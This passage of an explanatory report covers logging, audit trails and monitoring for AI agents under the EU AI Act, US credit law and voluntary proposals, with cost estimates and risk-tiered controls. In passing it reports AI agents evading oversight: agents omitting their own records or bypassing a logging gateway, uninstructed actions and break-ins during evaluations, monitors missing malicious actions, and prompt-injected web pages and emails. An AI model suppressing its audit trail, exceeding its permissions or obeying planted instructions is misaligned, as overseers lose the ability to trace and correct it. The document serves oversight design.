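How often to copy the hash depends on how many records the shop could tolerate losing. If its agent issues 20 refunds an hour and the shop copies the hash hourly, someone could remove up to about 20 records without contradicting the last copy. A hash is only 64 characters long, so the shop could easily copy it after every refund above €50.

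Lawful deletion creates another weak point. If a customer has the right to have her data erased, the draft replaces the record with a tombstone, which keeps the original hash but not the content. Auditing software then accepts the break in the chain. An employee who wanted to hide an improper refund could replace its record with a tombstone and cite privacy law. The shop should keep the customer's request and the name of the person who approved the deletion in another system, and check every tombstone against them.

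None of these measures reveals the unrecorded €60 refund. The draft notes that an agent which writes its own records could omit some, and recommends a separate recorder, such as a gateway, for agents at trust level L2 or above. It claims that the agent then can't suppress its own audit trail, but this is true only for actions that pass through the recorder. If the refund agent also has a key that works directly with the payment provider, it can issue a refund without going through the gateway.

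## Logging duties in law: the EU AI Act and US credit rules

OpenTelemetry's field names and the proposed audit trail are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will require logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. In the United States, lenders must already tell applicants why they were refused credit. A lender that uses agents needs good records to give those reasons accurately.

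### What providers and deployers must do

The EU AI Act divides logging duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or pays someone else to, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A firm that builds a recruitment agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to include events that help people to:

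- notice when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed substantially since its official assessment;
- monitor the system once it is on the market, which is the provider's job;
- monitor the system in use, which is the deployer's job.

The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in camera footage. That log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The article has no such list for recruitment agents, so a provider and a rejected candidate's lawyer could disagree about whether the log must include the parameters of each tool call.

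| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Builds a system that can log the relevant events (Article 12) | No separate duty |
| Keeping logs | Keeps those under its control (Article 19) | Keeps those under its control (Article 26(6)) |
| Monitoring | Monitors the system after release (Article 72) | Monitors its use, following the provider's instructions (Article 26(5)) |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authorities (Article 73) | Tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities (Article 26(5)) |

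Providers must keep only the logs under their control, according to the list of duties reprinted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and Article 26(6) limits the deployer's duty in the same way. This limit matters most when an organisation rents an agent. Suppose a vendor stores a recruitment agent's inputs and tool calls on its own servers and sends the employer only a log of scores. The employer fulfils its duty by keeping the scores, but it can't investigate a strange rejection without the vendor's help. The employer's contract should therefore give it access to the full log.

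According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, a deployer that identifies a risk must also, under Article 26(5), immediately inform the supplier, the distributor and the supervising authority, and stop using the system. But the article sets no fixed interval for checking the log, so the deployer could learn of a risk weeks late.

### The six-month minimum and its exceptions

Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If a recruitment agent rejects a candidate on 10 January 2028, the employer must keep the log of that run until at least 10 July.

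The main exception is that other EU or national law can set a different period. The full clause, reprinted by the compliance-software company Cyberday, mentions data-protection law in particular. Financial institutions that already have to document their internal governance keep the logs as part of that documentation. According to the text on the law firm activeMind.legal's website, these institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

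Six months may be too short for some purposes. If rejected candidates have a year to bring a discrimination claim, an employer that deletes the log after six months could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself. Failures can also go unnoticed for longer than that, as Anthropic's January incident may have.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act's timetable, also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to keep all the data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power covers the systems the Office supervises, including most of those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An order can stop further deletion, but it can't recover logs the operator has already deleted.

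A written retention policy is weak evidence that the logs exist. According to IAPP, most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An employer can test this by asking an employee to produce one candidate's complete record from five months ago.

### When the duties begin

The amendment postponed all three articles and set two dates:

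| Duties apply from | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Those that Annex III of the Act lists by their use | Recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI that is part of a product under the safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product | Medical devices |

The first group had been due to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union says it postponed this date because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

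The National Law Review includes machinery in the second group, but the amendment moved it to a separate arrangement. The European Commission has to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by the same date in August 2028. They have to reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others, but not Article 26, so a factory that uses such a machine may have no equivalent duty to keep the machine's logs.

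If a vendor puts a recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules, including the logging duties, apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later sales of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

It is unclear how this exemption will work for agents. A vendor may replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model can change which candidates the agent recommends even if the screens and tools stay the same. An employer would be unwise to rely on the exemption unless the vendor has said in writing which updates it thinks would end it.

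### The unfinished logging standards

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a model of the information to record. Smith reported on 5 June that it had reached its final draft (*Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). That month, ISO listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). If ISO kept to that schedule, it published the standard by about mid-August.

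The European version is further behind. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a final draft from 2026. In January, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date, less than six months before the first group of systems has to comply.

A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, deals more directly with the Act. According to VDE, it covers how to implement logging and choose events according to risk, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help. In June, EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft.

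The European bodies intend EN 18229-1 to become a harmonised standard. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 24970 has no such effect by itself. A buyer may learn something useful about the log from a vendor's claim that its agent follows the ISO standard, but the claim doesn't prove that the agent complies with Article 12.

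### One firm with three agents

An agent is not high-risk just because it is an agent. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe what kinds of technology an inspection body is competent to assess. Otherwise, the classification depends mainly on what the system is for. Suppose a firm in the EU uses these three agents:

| Agent | Runs a week | Probably high-risk? | A possible failure |
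|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment screening | 300 | Yes | Rejects suitable candidates for an unfair reason |
| Coding | 4,000 | No | Deletes a customer database |
| Meeting notes | 1,200 | No | Sends a confidential discussion to the wrong people |

The recruitment agent probably counts as high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, but must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. An agent that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify, but one that ranks candidates almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

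The coding agent can do at least as much damage, but software development is not on the list. The ordinary record of its work is the commit, a saved set of code changes. As Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, a commit shows what changed but not which agent, model or tools produced the change. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code packages, but a developer can easily check this by looking at a commit. If the firm kept no other log, an investigator could find the faulty line but not know which run wrote it.

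The meeting-notes agent is unlikely to be high-risk while it only summarises discussions. It could become high-risk if managers used it to score job interviews or compare employees' contributions, because Annex III also covers systems that evaluate candidates or monitor workers' performance. Under Article 25, a firm that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties, so a manager could create a logging duty for the firm just by changing how the agent is used.

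If the firm did only what the Act requires, it would log one agent in three and 300 of its 5,500 weekly runs, or about 5%, and it would not log the agent most able to delete data. The Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to help firms reconstruct every failure, so a firm that uses it as its logging policy will have large gaps in its logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the duties of deployers, and every logging duty in it concerns high-risk systems.

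### Why a credit refusal needs the messages between agents

US credit law applies to lending decisions regardless of the software used to make them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. If an agent refuses an applicant because it couldn't verify her income, but the lender tells her the reason was her payment history, the lender has broken the rule, even if the refusal was justified.

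In a 2023 circular on AI, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders to tick reasons on a sample form only if they were the real ones. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that the requirement is in Regulation B itself and that the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Banks get little help elsewhere, because the federal regulators' revised guidance on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

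The study describes agents that carried out identity checks for a US consumer credit product. A coordinating agent passed each application through four others, which verified documents, fetched credit-bureau data, checked which payment policy applied and decided whether further identity checks were needed. About four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

In such a system, no single model call contains the whole decision. Suppose an invented lender's agents handle an application like this:

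| Step | Sender | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Document agent | Income agent | Payslip unreadable, no income figure found |
| 2 | Income agent | Decision agent | Monthly income: $0 |
| 3 | Decision agent | Letter program | Refuse, income too low |

The record of the decision agent's model call looks sensible, because refusing an applicant with no income follows the lender's policy. Only the first two messages show that the applicant's income was unknown, not zero, and that the error arose between the document agent and the income agent. An accurate letter would probably have said that the lender couldn't verify her income, and she could then have sent a clearer payslip.

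Guda and his co-authors therefore treated the messages between agents, rather than the model calls, as the main audit evidence. A log with the full input to every model call might contain the same text, but an auditor would have to work out which agent's output went into which call. The log would also omit any step that an ordinary program carried out without a model.

The messages also have to be linked to the application. In the original system, the tool logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from a case number could not reliably find the tool calls behind the decision. The team added the case number to every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the chain of tool calls for any case. A trace identifier alone might not have been enough, because one application can involve several runs, for instance when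 the applicant sends a missing document a week later.

In another failure, the agents kept applying an extra identity check that the compliance team had dropped for applicants above a certain credit score, because nobody had yet approved the new policy for the agents' use. Internal auditors, rather than the system's monitoring, discovered this. Recording the policy version helps here only if someone compares it with the version that should have been in force. The study is inconsistent about whether the approval step caused this failure or was part of the remedy.

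About one applicant in nine had only one working contact channel, such as a phone number but no email address, and so couldn't pass the two-step sign-in. These applicants never entered the agents' pipeline or appeared in the decision records, so a reviewer who samples the agents' decisions would not find them. Guda and colleagues consider it unsettled what a lender owes people it excludes this way.

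The evidence comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and the audit records are confidential. The results may not hold for other lenders, but the reason for recording messages applies wherever one agent's conclusion becomes another agent's input.

### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough to explain a refusal contains a lot of information about the applicant. The recruitment agent's log holds CVs, the meeting agent's holds colleagues' remarks, and the coding agent's holds everything a developer typed into it. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data-protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data that organisations handle under the Act. The GDPR also covers agents that are not high-risk, so it limits any log the firm keeps for the meeting-notes agent, even though Article 12 does not require one.

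Under the GDPR, the firm needs a specific purpose for the data, and may keep no more of it, and for no longer, than that purpose requires. "We might need it one day" is not a specific purpose. The firm could write rules like these for its three agents:

| | Recruitment | Coding | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Investigate wrong or unfair rejections | Trace harmful changes to code and data | Find notes that went to the wrong people |
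| Who can read the content | Named investigators, but not the hiring manager | Security staff and the agent's owner | One named investigator, after a complaint |
| Deletion | After six months, or later for a stated reason | When older changes are unlikely to need investigation | Content after a few weeks, the record of recipients later |

Deletion is the hardest of these to settle. Suppose a rejected candidate asks the firm after two months to erase her data. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that the firm needs to meet a legal obligation, so once Article 26(6) applies, the firm can probably keep the log until the six months are over. The exception doesn't cover the notes from her interview if no law requires the firm to keep them. The firm also has to find every copy of her data, including any in a monitoring vendor's system.

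Replacing names with codes reduces the exposure of personal data. In the credit system, a program extracted only the necessary fields from each document and replaced personal details with codes before passing the data to the model. The key linking codes to people stayed in the lender's own environment. Routine reviewers could work with such a log, and an investigator could request the key for a single case. The drawback was that the model no longer received the full document and had to pass unusual cases to a person.

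Monitoring an agent often means monitoring the employee who uses it. A coding agent's log shows when a developer started work, what she asked and how often she needed help. According to the European Commission's guidance on Article 26, deployers must notify workers' representatives and the affected workers when they use a high-risk system in the workplace. That rule wouldn't cover the coding agent, but under the GDPR the firm still has to tell its developers what it records about them and why.

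The firm should also state what managers may not do with the logs. If the firm collects logs to trace harmful code and a manager then uses them to rank developers, the purpose has changed, and the firm needs a separate legal justification. If an AI system does the ranking, that system probably falls under Annex III itself, because it is meant to evaluate workers.

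## Proposals for what every agent must log

The EU's AI Act would require the firm in the previous section to log only its recruitment agent. Several organisations have published proposals that could also cover its coding and meeting-notes agents, but following them is voluntary.

The broadest proposal is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which followed a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The Singapore government's separate framework for agentic AI treats an agent's identity as a core measure for limiting risk.

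The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a catalogue of security requirements from OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* is advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and recommends several AWS products.

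| Proposal | Scope | What to record | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | AI agents in general | Inputs, tool calls with parameters, outputs and outcomes | Developers build the log; deployers configure and monitor it |
| Singapore's government | Agentic AI | An identity for tracking each agent | Whoever the organisation makes accountable for the agent |
| OWASP | All AI systems, at three levels of assurance | Time, user, session, model version, a hash of the input and other metadata | The organisation, which chooses its level |
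| NIST, NSA and CISA | Training and evaluation of highly capable agents; may also apply to deployers | Evidence for investigating incidents, including model weights and environments | The organisation; its leaders approve starts and restarts |
| AWS | Agents that its customers build | Time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, rationale and outcome | The customer |

Four of the proposals can also be compared on reasoning traces, protection and alerts:

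| Proposal | Reasoning traces | Protection | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Included, with the plans an agent rejected | Measures that reveal tampering | Deployers set alerts on the log |
| OWASP | No prompts or responses by default | Restricted access, encryption and masking | Real-time visibility for detecting threats |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Covered by separate US guidance from May | Attack tests on the monitors; a shutdown policy for outages and tampering | Decoys that reveal access outside an agent's limits |
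| AWS | A rationale for each decision | Storage that nobody can alter; redaction before writing | Saved searches for investigators |

The OWASP fields and protections come from a March 2026 draft, available in a partly Japanese version as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*. Monitoring and logging moved from chapter 13 in that draft to chapter 12 in version 1.0. OWASP warns that requirement numbers may change between versions, so a contract should cite v1.0-C12.1.1 rather than 12.1.1.

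### What the proposed fields would show about a refund

AWS's seven fields would show which agent issued the invented shop's €84 refund, when, why and with what outcome. They don't include the amount, the customer or Ortiz's approval, so a team that copied the list unchanged could not check the shop's €50 rule. AWS offers the list as a basis for a firm's own format, so the shop could add the missing fields.

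The OWASP draft would require the log to identify the customer, the session and the model version. The log would hold only a hash of the customer's message unless the shop turned on content logging. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to the refund table in the first section because it covers both the parameters and the outcome of a tool call.

AWS and the OWASP draft both recommend removing personal data before it reaches the log. AWS calls this the only reliable point to remove it, because everyone who reads a log containing personal data is handling that data. But redaction can destroy the evidence of a privacy failure. If the shop's agent sends one customer's address to another customer, a log that masks both people's details can't show who received what. Replacing the details with codes and keeping the key elsewhere, as the US lender in the previous section did, would preserve the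 evidence.

How a firm classifies a record may matter as much as which fields the record contains. AWS suggests keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If a developer files tool parameters under debugging, a firm that follows this suggestion will delete them within two weeks. They would have been gone before anyone found Anthropic's incidents or OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal, but would have been available in every case if filed as compliance logs.

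Logs also seem to be less well protected in practice than in the proposals. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the agent's runtime (the software that runs it) write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. It also lists events that the other proposals' fields could easily miss, such as installing a new skill, using a credential or updating the agent's memory.

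### What the US practices add for deployers

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, not for a shop with a refund agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened during evaluations. Several of the practices would still be useful to any firm.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Their examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The definition excludes an agent's response to instructions that an attacker hid in something it read, because the agencies count that response as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

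An investigator needs the agent's inputs to answer that question. Suppose the shop's agent refunds €400 to an unknown card. If a customer's email contained hidden text telling it to, the shop needs a defence against such emails. If no input contained that instruction, the shop has a problem with the agent. An investigator can't tell which happened from a log that holds only the tool call and a hash of the email, unless someone still has the email.

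The agencies recommend using canaries, decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shop could add a fictitious customer to its database and raise an alert whenever an agent opens her record. This should produce few false alarms because no genuine task involves her, although an agent that searches the whole database could trigger one. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should check that their monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

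Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the monitoring practice covers the model, its harness, the host computer and the network, but not identity. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, but the objection is reasonable. An agent that uses a stolen password may look like an ordinary user to the organisation it attacks, as might have happened to the portal's owner or Hugging Face. Parnes also calls for an agent inventory, longer retention and records that agents can't reach.

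### The case for a full record from every agent

A firm can't know in advance which run it will need to investigate. Meta's agent only answered a question, and Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that the company's first search had left out. If a firm decides beforehand to keep only brief logs of some runs, it will have little detail with which to investigate any unexpected failure among them.

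An organisation cannot count on repeating an agent's run to find out what happened. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified several problems, including that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Kainan and Hershman add that a firm can question a human programmer about an old change but cannot question an agent whose session has ended. They therefore want the session log to be as complete as the harness can make it, with prompts, reasoning traces, replies, and the arguments and results of every tool call. The problem they describe is real, though their employer would benefit from demand for such records.

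With a full record, an organisation can also answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agent ran. Suppose a firm learns in June that a supplier's web page has contained hidden instructions for AI agents since April. It needs to know which of its 40 agents read the page and what they did next. The meeting-notes agent may have opened it to check a product name. A log of only payments and deletions would miss that visit, but a log of every input would show the visit and the text the agent received.

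In May 2026, CISA announced guidance, written with partner agencies, on adopting AI agents. According to TechInformed, the guidance calls for operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including prompts, tool calls, actions, memory use and internal reasoning, and to use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. Participants in the NIST workshop also asked for telemetry on an agent's reasoning, because ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss an injected instruction or a change in a model's behaviour.

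The case for logging reasoning traces is weaker than the case for logging inputs and tool calls. A trace can reveal to an investigator that an agent considered a forbidden plan and rejected it, which no other record would show. But traces are poor evidence of what an agent did or why, and in Anthropic's test, a monitor was less likely to flag malicious actions when it could read them.

### The case for fitting the record to the risk

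Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a firm should log at a useful level of detail instead of capturing every reasoning step and tool call, and monitor most heavily where a failure would do the most harm. In their example, a bank uses agents to check new customers, and storing and processing a log of every model call, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive. Money alone would not make complete logging possible either, because the data is spread across companies that don't share it.

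The bank would then have to screen the records for failures, which takes computing power, and pay people who understand lending to examine whatever the screening flags. Their time is limited, so examining a strange meeting summary leaves less time for the case of a loan applicant whom an agent may have rejected unfairly. Treating all agents equally can therefore leave the dangerous ones with less attention than they need.

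Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. A firm that can't afford to monitor everything already monitors selectively. If it chose openly, based on risk, its managers could at least examine the choice.

Recording less also limits the damage if someone steals the log. A full record of what the bank's agents did would contain identity documents and credit histories, and possibly passwords that appeared in tool results. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends selective logging for this reason, and also recommends strict limits on who can read the logs.

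Srikumar and Nguyen cite network security as a precedent for sampling, since tools such as NetFlow can record one packet in 1,000. If an intruder copies data in 50,000 packets, about 50 will appear in the sample. But a wrong refund may be a single tool call, which a sample would probably miss. The comparison therefore supports sampling the runs people read, but not the actions a firm records.

They object to relying on restrictions alone because restrictions work only for predicted failures. Ranking agents by risk, as they propose, has the same limitation because it also requires prediction. Any ranking therefore needs a minimum record for every agent, however harmless the agent looks.

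The Singapore Consensus is compatible with either position. It recommends that developers build logs that can hold reasoning traces, but lets deployers configure logging to suit the agent's context. Srikumar contributed to it, so she may not see a conflict between the two documents.

### What storage, screening and review cost

Suppose a large firm's agents complete 200,000 runs a day. A compact record of 50 KB per run would produce 10 GB a day, or 3.65 TB a year. A detailed record of 2 MB per run would produce 400 GB a day, or 146 TB a year.

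The table uses invented prices and assumes that the firm keeps a full year of records. Storage costs €20 per terabyte a month. An inexpensive AI model reads every run once for €0.10 per million tokens, assuming four bytes per token. It flags 1% of runs, and a person who costs €40 an hour spends five minutes on each flagged run.

| | 50 KB per run | 2 MB per run |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 3.65 TB | 146 TB |
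| Storage per year | €876 | €35,040 |
| AI screening per year | €91,250 | €3,650,000 |
| Human review per year | €2,433,000 | €2,433,000 |

At these prices, screening the detailed records costs about 100 times as much as storing them. Reviewing the alerts from even the compact records would take about 21 people working eight hours a day, because the number of alerts depends on the number of runs, not their size. Monitoring everything intensively is therefore expensive, as Srikumar and Nguyen say, but storage accounts for little of the cost. Storage could cost much more with a monitoring product that charges for every gigabyte it indexes, so a firm may want to keep old records in plain storage and index them only for an investigation.

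Much of a 2 MB record may also be repetition. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model with every call. If each of 20 steps adds 10 KB, the run contains only 200 KB of new text, but the inputs to all 20 calls add up to 2,100 KB:

10 + 20 + 30 + … + 200 = 2,100

Storing each addition once would reduce the 146 TB to about 15 TB, and screening it once would reduce the screening bill to about €365,000. The log must then record when the harness shortened or summarised the conversation. Otherwise, an investigator could assume that the model still had an instruction that the harness had removed.

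Srikumar and Nguyen use Anthropic's constitutional classifiers to show how quickly screening costs can fall. These programs check a model's output for policy violations in real time. They initially added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged.

If the light check costs *c*, the expensive check costs *e* and the light check flags a share *q* of the traffic, the total is

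*c* + *qe*

Suppose the light check adds 0.5%, the expensive check would add 23% if it ran on all traffic, and the light check flags 2% of that traffic. The total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%. If the light check flagged 20%, the total would be 5.1%. The light check would therefore save less for agents whose normal work looks suspicious, such as those that test a firm's security.

The 1% figure may not apply to agents in general. Anthropic's classifiers look for policy violations in what a model writes, but a wrong refund may be detectable only by comparing it with other records. Still, since the overhead fell from 23% to 1%, a firm shouldn't reject screening because of an old overhead figure.

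### A minimum for every agent, and more as possible harm rises

One compromise, given the costs, is for the firm to record broadly but screen and review according to risk. OWASP also organises its whole standard by risk, in three levels. The first is an essential baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. The second is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the third is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most systems in production.

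For agents, the compulsory minimum could consist of:

- the agent, its owner, and the person it acts for;
- the time, and the versions of the model, the harness and the policy;
- every tool call that changes or sends something, with its parameters, result and approval;
- the address of every file, page or database record that the agent read;
- refused and failed attempts;
- changes to the agent's permissions, tools or instructions, and any agents it started.

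The firm should store these records for about a year where the agent cannot access them, and a program should check them at least once a day. If a parameter is confidential, such as the text of a meeting summary, the main record can instead link to a separate store with stricter access and earlier deletion.

The list of addresses partly meets the strongest argument for full records. After learning that the supplier's web page was poisoned, the firm could find every agent that had opened it. But unless the firm had kept a copy, it would not know what the page contained that day, so keeping only the addresses loses some information.

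Further requirements would then depend on the harm an agent could do:

| | Meeting-notes agent | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | Confidential notes reach an outsider | Money goes to the wrong person | The agent deletes a customer database |
| Additional content | None | Customer's message, order and refund rule | Full prompts, command output and reasoning trace |
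| Screening | Daily check of recipients, plus a random 1% of runs | Check before each refund, and a daily comparison with the provider | AI monitor during the run |
| Prior approval | Sending notes outside the firm | Refunds above €50 | Deleting data or changing live systems |
| Response to a serious alert | Same working day | Within an hour, with refunds blocked until then | Immediate pause until someone responds |

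Requiring approval before an email goes to outside recipients is worthwhile even for the meeting-notes agent, because nobody can reliably retract a sent email. Requiring approval for every internal summary would only train people to approve without checking.

With assumed volumes, the firm's 200,000 daily runs might cost this much:

| Agents | Runs a day | Record per run | Kept for a year | AI screening per year |
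|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | 150,000 | 50 KB | 2.7 TB | About €700, for the random 1% |
| Refunds | 40,000 | 200 KB | 2.9 TB | €73,000 |
| Coding | 10,000 | 2 MB | 7.3 TB | €182,500 |
| Total | 200,000 | | 12.9 TB | About €256,000 |

AI screening would cost about 7% of the €3.65 million it would cost to read a detailed record of every run. If the screening still flagged 1% of the runs it read, people would have about 515 alerts a day to review instead of 2,000, which would take five or six people instead of 21. The rules would add some alerts. The saving depends on how many agents the firm counts as low-risk, so a manager with a tight budget has a reason to rank agents' risk too low. Someone other than that manager should approve the ranking.

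*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving different readers separate views of a detailed record. Developers can see errors and the detailed course of a run, while users see the important steps and the current state. Someone affected by an action sees only that action, the stated reason for it, the provider responsible and how to seek a remedy. The shop's customer could then learn why an agent refused her refund without seeing anyone else's data.

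### When an agent's permissions change

A ranking is valid only for the agent as it was when the firm assessed it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that could only read documents when the firm ranked it may have gained one of these tools since.

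Suppose the firm ranks its meeting-notes agent as low-risk on 1 March. On 12 March, a manager connects it to the customer database and the email system so that it can send clients a list of agreed actions. If the firm reviews its rankings every quarter, the agent could work with clients' data until the end of May under rules meant for internal summaries. Raising its level in June would not recover the missing content from March.

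The level should therefore follow from the agent's permissions, and the system that grants permissions should enforce it. When the manager requests access to the customer database, that system can look up the level the new access requires and withhold access until the fuller log, the monitor and the approval rule are working. This works even if the manager doesn't know the ranking exists.

The system has to consider combinations of permissions. It may be acceptable for a low-risk agent to read confidential notes or to send email, but an agent that can do both can send the notes to a competitor. A rule that rates an agent by its riskiest single tool would miss this, so the firm needs extra rules for dangerous pairs of permissions.

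An agent can also act through another agent's permissions. If the meeting-notes agent can ask the refund agent to pay a client, it can in effect move money. The whole chain of runs, including the first agent's inputs, should then be logged at the level the refund requires. Since the firm may not know at the start that a run will lead to a payment, it could keep the full content of every run for a day and discard the extra content only if the run stayed within its level.

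The firm should check whether these rules work by comparing its records with the current settings. To support a claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues require the model, tool definitions and controls (such as the approval rule) named in the run's records to match the versions in force. The firm can also check each tool call against the list of tools it assessed. If the meeting-notes agent calls a refund tool that isn't on its list, either someone changed its permissions without a new assessment or the permission system failed.

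An agent's behaviour or use can change while its permissions stay the same. A new model may behave differently with the same tools, so the Singapore Consensus recommends that deployers reconfirm an agent's identity credentials when the agent or its underlying model changes. Employees may also start relying on answers they used to verify, as someone did at Meta, and no permission system will detect that. The owner should therefore reassess the agent at fixed intervals, and after any incident, by asking the people who use its output what they do with it.

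### Who may grant an exception

A firm will sometimes have a good reason to run an agent below the required standard. For example, a vendor's product may not yet export tool parameters, or a test may need a safeguard switched off. If there is no formal procedure, teams are likely to make these exceptions themselves without telling anyone.

The October practices suggest that senior leaders should decide serious cases, since an organisation following them starts or resumes training runs, evaluations and deployments only if those leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. A director need not sign off on every missing field in a meeting-notes log, but an agent's owner should never approve her own exception, because she gains from an early launch while customers or another department may be harmed.

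| Agent's possible harm | Who grants the exception | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as internal meeting notes | Head of security | 90 days |
| Moderate, such as refunds | Heads of security and finance together | 30 days |
| High, such as deleting live data | A senior executive, on the advice of security | 7 days |

These durations are suggestions. The written exception should name the agent, the missing record or monitor, the reason, and what the firm will do instead to cover the gap. For example, if a vendor's log omits refund amounts, the shop could lower the agent's refund limit to €20 and compare its refunds with the payment provider's list every hour.

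An exception should end on its expiry date or when the agent gains a permission, changes its model or has an incident, whichever comes first. The firm can enforce this by giving the agent credentials that expire at the same time, since a 30-day exception can easily last a year if someone has to remember to switch the agent off. A more senior person should decide on a second renewal, because a gap that needs two renewals is probably permanent.

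Some requirements should allow no exceptions. Every agent needs an identity and an owner, and every action that moves money, deletes data or sends something outside the firm needs a record that the agent can't alter. If the agent's own software can't produce that record, a gateway or the receiving system may be able to. If neither can, the firm should remove the agent's ability to take that action.

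A firm should include exempt agents in the total when it calculates its monitoring coverage. If it has 40 agents, fully monitors 30 and exempts the other ten, its coverage is 75%. Leaving out the exempt agents would raise the reported figure to 100% with no additional monitoring.
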